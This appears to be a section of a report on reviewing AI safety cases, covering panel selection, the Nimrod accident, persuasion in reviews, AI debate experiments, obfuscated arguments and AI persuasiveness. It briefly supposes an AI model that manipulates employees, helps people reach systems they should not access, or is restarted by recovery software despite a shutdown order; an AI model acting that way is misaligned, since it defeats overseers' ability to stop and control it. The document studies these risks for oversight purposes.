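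Knowledge from another field proved useful in one exercise. The team compared its case with British guidance on employees who harm their own organisation and found three risks it had overlooked: the AI might influence employees, teach malicious ones new skills, or help somebody reach systems and data they shouldn't have access to. The team had no time to investigate these risks further.

The team also designed tests of understanding. In one, the decision-maker has to find two or three planted errors without knowing how many there are. In another, they explain the system without notes and then answer questions for 15 minutes. Other tests require a written prediction before an expert reveals the answer.

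Nobody took these tests, so the trial can't show whether they distinguish people who understand a case from people who have only memorised it, or whether people who pass make better decisions. Barrett and colleagues say they devised tests for all five abilities in all four parts, but the entry for revising the safety argument reads "Test not yet developed". Each team member also worked on only one of the four parts, although a real decision-maker would need to understand all of them.

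The trial does show that a small team can apply the framework to an invented company and find gaps. When people who had helped build the case had to write down what they understood, they found that they were still unsure about important parts of it. One had read how well the safeguards were supposed to work but had no way to verify it. No second team used an ordinary safety case for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of this came from the new method and how much from spending 12 weeks on the problem.

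### Choosing the panel and recording the gaps

The organiser can look for missing knowledge before a review starts by listing the main claims and asking each prospective reviewer how they would judge them. For the 7-day example, the result could be:

| Claim | Safety engineer | Incident responder | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects new attacks in time. | From documents | From experience | No |
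| The model goes offline within a day and stays offline. | From documents | From documents | No |
| Executives follow the emergency protocol. | No | From experience | No |
| The tests reveal what the model can do. | No | No | From experience |

None of the reviewers has run the kind of servers that the shutdown depends on. The organiser should recruit someone who has, even for a day. Three of the claims each depend on one experienced person, and nobody else could notice if that person were wrong. A second expert is worth recruiting for any claim that could decide the case by itself.

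People may overstate what they know, so the organiser can check the important entries with a few seed questions. The table also can't show knowledge that nobody realises is relevant. One place on the panel should therefore go to someone from a different field, such as an investigator of employee fraud.

Some gaps will remain because no suitable expert exists or is available in time. The final report should list them separately from the claims that reviewers examined without finding a problem. An entry could read: "Nobody on the panel could judge whether the recovery software obeys a shutdown order. The one-day claim depends on this. The developer must show a test result before release." Until the developer does so, the one-day claim is unsupported, even if no reviewer objected to it.

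## How persuasive speakers and texts change the results

A panel can have all the knowledge it needs and still reach the wrong verdict because somebody argued well. A fluent safety case can lead readers to stop looking for flaws, a strong speaker can persuade a panel with weak evidence, and panel members can shift towards the majority view between rounds. An organiser can look for traces of all these effects in the written record of a review.

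### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft without automatic fire suppression. The Nimrod fleet's safety case, finished the year before, had concluded that the aircraft was safe. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his investigation of the accident, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000 but missed the key dangers, according to the extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

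*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how safety cases win approval. Consultants made the documents long to justify their invoices and to add a "thud factor". The Nimrod safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, although 40% of the risks were still open or poorly mitigated, including the one that later destroyed the aircraft. Hardly anyone at the Nimrods' home base knew that the safety case existed.

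The document probably didn't change many minds, because the people involved already assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway", but it gave them a reason not to check. The readers were at fault as well as the writers, since they could have asked why 40% of the risks were open without understanding fuel pipes.

When persuasive writing has swayed a review, the record will show approval in a single meeting, few questions, and comments about wording instead of evidence. The organiser can counter this by giving readers the list of open risks before the main text. Readers can also write down, in their own words, which evidence supports the main claim, which shows whether they have reviewed the argument or can only repeat the summary.

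In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave held that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He wanted safety cases to be short, written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases". According to a presentation by UK MAA (2014), the military aviation regulator, the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name.

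This weakens one of the objections to risk cases described earlier. Feakins and colleagues count the Ministry of Defence's decision as a rejection of the method, but the presentation lists only the renaming as rejected. Also, Haddon-Cave's risk case was a slimmer safety case, whereas Clymer and colleagues want outside critics to write a separate document. The decision is therefore weak evidence against their proposal.

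### Should a safety case be compelling?

Feakins and colleagues take their definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence. It requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe. An invalid argument can still be compelling, because "compelling" describes an argument's effect on the reader. An author trying to write something compelling also has a reason to leave out whatever weakens it.

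Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases become self-fulfilling prophecies because their writers set out to show that an aircraft is safe instead of asking why it might not be. Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases make people reason worse. But the safety engineer Tim Kelly holds that the whole purpose of a safety case is to make a compelling argument, and that companies go wrong when they aim to produce a document. Even so, he warns of detail that is only superficially compelling, and of coloured diagrams that make readers feel confident.

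Both sides see the same danger, so they mostly disagree about who should use the word. Reviewers can sensibly use it for an argument they have attacked and failed to break, but using it as an instruction to authors encourages salesmanship. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid suggested a better instruction, which is to argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and to say where more work is needed. The text in the 7-day example could then open with the unsolved problem of detecting new types of attack, so readers would see the weakest part of the argument first.

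### Can judges find the truth between two advocates?

AI researchers have tested how well people judge a dispute between two skilled advocates, a set-up they call debate. They hope that people can use it to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a language model read a science-fiction story and a question about it, then one argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judges couldn't read the story. They saw three rounds of argument, at most 900 words in total, in which software marked every quotation that really came from the story.

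Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Judges who heard a single advocate, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, were right 78% of the time.

Two later experiments used questions about the real world. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), researchers recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked about little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the judges' accuracy without any arguments.

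| Experiment | Two debaters | One advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

Two debaters helped more than a single advocate did every time, but the result in the last row is uncertain. Its percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after. With so few judges, the true accuracy after a debate could be from about 47% to 68%. Debate moved people away from false beliefs, but it's not clear that it made them more accurate than a coin toss. The nine-point gap between the two final scores could also be due to chance.

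The large gain in the story experiment depended on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story. Both debaters had also read the whole text. The critics of Google DeepMind's safety case had no such access, so these experiments provide little evidence of how well a judge would do in a dispute like that. To get the benefit of debate, an organiser should give the critic the same documents the author has and let the adjudicator look up whatever either of them cites.

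When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, an AI judge answered questions about stories more accurately after debates, because the selection helped the advocate for the right answer more. The same judge became less accurate after hearing a single advocate. A safety case that nobody challenges also presents only one side, so if the finding carries over to safety cases, a developer who makes the text more persuasive makes its readers worse at judging it.

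The results also depend on how the judge treats a critic's statements. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports tests on code and logic problems, where a program can check the answers. Debate helped if the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and if the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. It didn't help in two pairings of models, where the judge checked far less once a critic had spoken and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony rather than something to check. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate. This is encouraging for small reviews, though further rounds are still useful when the author changes the claim, as in the dispute about detection.

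A correct verdict may rest on the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) object in *FindTheFlaws* that most experiments record whether the judge's decision was right but hardly ever whether the judge found the real error. Suppose an adjudicator rejects the shutdown claim because the critic spoke persuasively about a wrong date in the test record. The verdict is right, since the recovery software would restart the model, but the developer will correct the date and resubmit the same faulty system. A ruling should therefore name the flaw and the document that shows it.

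The record of a discussion can contain signs that a persuasive speaker swayed the results. Estimates may jump after one person speaks, even though nobody has added a new fact. The adjudicator's reasons may repeat the winner's phrases and cite no document. A simple precaution is to ask everyone who changes an estimate to write down the fact that changed it, and to have someone else check that fact.

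### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Access to the documents helps a judge only if somebody can say where to look. Suppose the developer defends the shutdown claim with an argument in 100 small steps about how its software behaves. The critic has good reason to think the conclusion is false, but neither the critic nor the argument's author can find the faulty step.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) call an argument obfuscated if it contains a flaw that neither debater has enough computation to find. False claims can win if the adjudicator sides with the argument's author whenever the critic can't locate a mistake. But siding with the critic in these cases lets anyone defeat a long, sound argument by insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

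Researchers have proposed a different game, prover-estimator debate, to avoid this problem. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each one a probability, so it can express doubt without pointing to one wrong step. The designers set the rewards so that an obfuscated argument should be a losing strategy.

The method works only if small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much, and long arguments often fail this test. If 100 independent steps must all be true, 99% confidence in each gives about 37% confidence in the conclusion, while 99.9% gives about 90%. Hardly any reviewer can tell 99% from 99.9%. In such cases the protocol returns no answer, which is safe but leaves the dispute open. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) adds that the protocol's guarantees rely on a weaker notion of equilibrium than earlier work did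 and hold only on average. A guarantee averaged over many questions gives little assurance to a board deciding on one safety case.

When people review a safety case, a more practical defence is to put the burden of proof on the author, so that an argument nobody can check doesn't count in the author's favour. The critic should still have to give a positive reason for doubt, such as a drill in which the model came back online. The author can often replace a long chain of reasoning with a direct test. An unannounced shutdown with the recovery software running is better evidence than a 100-step argument about what the software ought to do.

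### When an AI writes the argument

Developers and critics can both use language models to write, so it matters how persuasive these models are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June 2026 and later revised. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

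| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same kind of debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics themselves, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. In another experiment, an AI raised more money for a charity than canvassers whose firm had collected for that charity for seven years.

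The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Whether readers felt lied to had almost no correlation (0.05) with how many of the persuader's claims were false.

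Checking 37 claims at 15 minutes each would take more than nine hours, but the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Reviewers could also face more claims than they have time to check if a language model writes the safety case or a critic submits 500 generated objections. The organiser should limit the length of both sides' submissions to what the reviewers can check in the time they have. A developer may also have access to a more persuasive model than its critics do, perhaps an unreleased one, and that model could be the one under review.

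These numbers probably don't apply directly to safety reviews. The participants were online volunteers giving opinions about policy, where changing your mind isn't a mistake, while reviewers know more and have weeks to read. But knowledge gave only slight protection in the experiment. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew little.

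When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A board is therefore most at risk of being swayed if it votes straight after a presentation. Waiting a few days might help, but the researchers did not test delays that short.

### Drifting towards the majority

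Experts in an anonymous Delphi panel can't sway each other by speaking well, but they learn what the group thinks, which can also influence them. In an early test of this, Cyphert and Gant (1971) asked a panel to rate goals for a school of education, then falsely reported that others valued a goal the panel had rated low. In the next round, the panel rated that goal well above average, though it had received no argument for it.

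Rowe and Wright (1996) compared forecasters who saw the group's figures with forecasters who saw other people's reasons. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. This supports circulating reasons along with the average, or even instead of it.

Language models also conform to the majority. Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judge a debate and then discuss it. Copies in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Copies with the right answer changed it more often than copies with the wrong one.

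Seven-member panels that mixed different models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%. This casts further doubt on the result from the panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini described earlier, which stopped as soon as its answers were close together. The copies may have agreed only because they had seen each other's numbers.

Discussion barely changed human judges' accuracy. Individual judges were right 63% of the time after reading a debate and 62% of the time after discussing it. When small groups took a majority vote without discussion, their accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Discussion may still help in a safety review, where members know different things, because these judges had all read the same transcript.

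An expert can reasonably move towards the group's average, because other people's estimates are evidence too. But it is a mistake to then treat the agreement as if each expert had reached it independently. A sign of conformity in the record is that the range of estimates narrows from round to round while the list of reasons stays the same.

To tell whether experts are swayed by each other's reasons or by the majority's numbers, an organiser can ask each expert for one estimate made alone, a second after reading the others' reasons, and a third after seeing their numbers. Suppose an expert who thinks a late shutdown is 40% likely moves to 37% after reading the reasons and to 20% after seeing the numbers. Most of the change then came from seeing the majority's numbers. The adjudicator should ask this expert what the 40% was based on and report the answer alongside the final average.

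### Experts who hardly moved

People are sometimes harder to influence than this. In two projects on catastrophic risk, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict important events, found that long arguments between experts changed few minds.

The first was a tournament in 2022, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. They exchanged arguments for four months and had incentives to share their best ones. At the end, the median superforecaster still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

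*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics worked together for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end.

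These results are compatible with the persuasion experiments because the participants were different. The forecasters had thought about AI risk for a long time and had heard most of the arguments, and the second project chose people because they disagreed. The judges in the debate experiments were new to their questions. Having already worked through the arguments probably protects people from being persuaded, but disagreement alone doesn't. Of the people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to Hackenburg and colleagues' AI.

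In a safety review, board members and adjudicators are usually closer to the newcomers, so they need the most protection from fluent texts and good speakers. For specialists with a public position on AI risk, the greater danger may be that evidence doesn't change their minds. An organiser shouldn't take a stable estimate as a sign of good judgement, since at least one of two groups whose estimates differ by a factor of 170 must be badly wrong. More discussion is unlikely to bring the groups closer, so it would be more useful to have them agree on an observable result that would change their minds, such as the outcome of the next shutdown drill.

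### Which remedies are worth the effort

Letting judges check sources has the best support, from the story experiment and from the model pairings in which judges stopped checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) takes this idea furthest, with a protocol in which a person accepts an AI's claim only if it passes a series of checks, and what the AI says in its own favour doesn't count. If a false claim has a 20% chance of passing each of three independent checks, it has a 0.8% chance of passing them all. But the AI's answers can steer the person towards checks it will pass. A reviewer can reduce this risk by choosing some of the checks before reading the developer's argument.

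Asking for estimates before and after discussion takes almost no effort. It doesn't prevent persuasion, but the earlier estimates are needed to detect it. Judges should also state how confident they are and be free to leave a question undecided. When Khan and colleagues excluded answers given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. The same approach worked less well in the 2026 experiment with human judges, where even those who were at least 85% confident were right only 75% of the time.

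Exchanging arguments in writing removes tone of voice and leaves a record. Judges lose little when they only read, since people who could question the debaters in the story experiment were no more accurate than people who only read the transcript. But the persuasive AI did all its persuading in text, so writing does not protect against it, and written exchanges also need the length limit.

Anonymity is less effective than its reputation suggests, because it hides famous names but not which answer is in the majority or how fluently a text is written. It can also hide information the adjudicator may need, such as whether the person who doubts the recovery software has ever worked with it.

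Swapping sides takes more work than the other remedies, but it can separate the strength of a claim from the skill of its advocate. Suppose team A defends the 7-day claim, team B attacks it, and 70% of the judges accept it. The teams then swap sides before new judges, and 40% accept it. The average, 55%, is a fairer measure of how convincing the claim is, and the other 15 points in the first result came from team A's skill. This works only if each team argues about equally well on either side, which is doubtful when one of them built the system. An assigned critic may also be less effective than a sincere one.

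Few reviews have the resources for a second team, but they can at least vary the reading order. The debate researchers did this for their AI judges, which tended to favour an answer because of its position. Half of the review panel can read the safety case first while the other half starts with the critic's document. If the two halves reach different verdicts, the organiser should find out why before anyone reports a result to the board.
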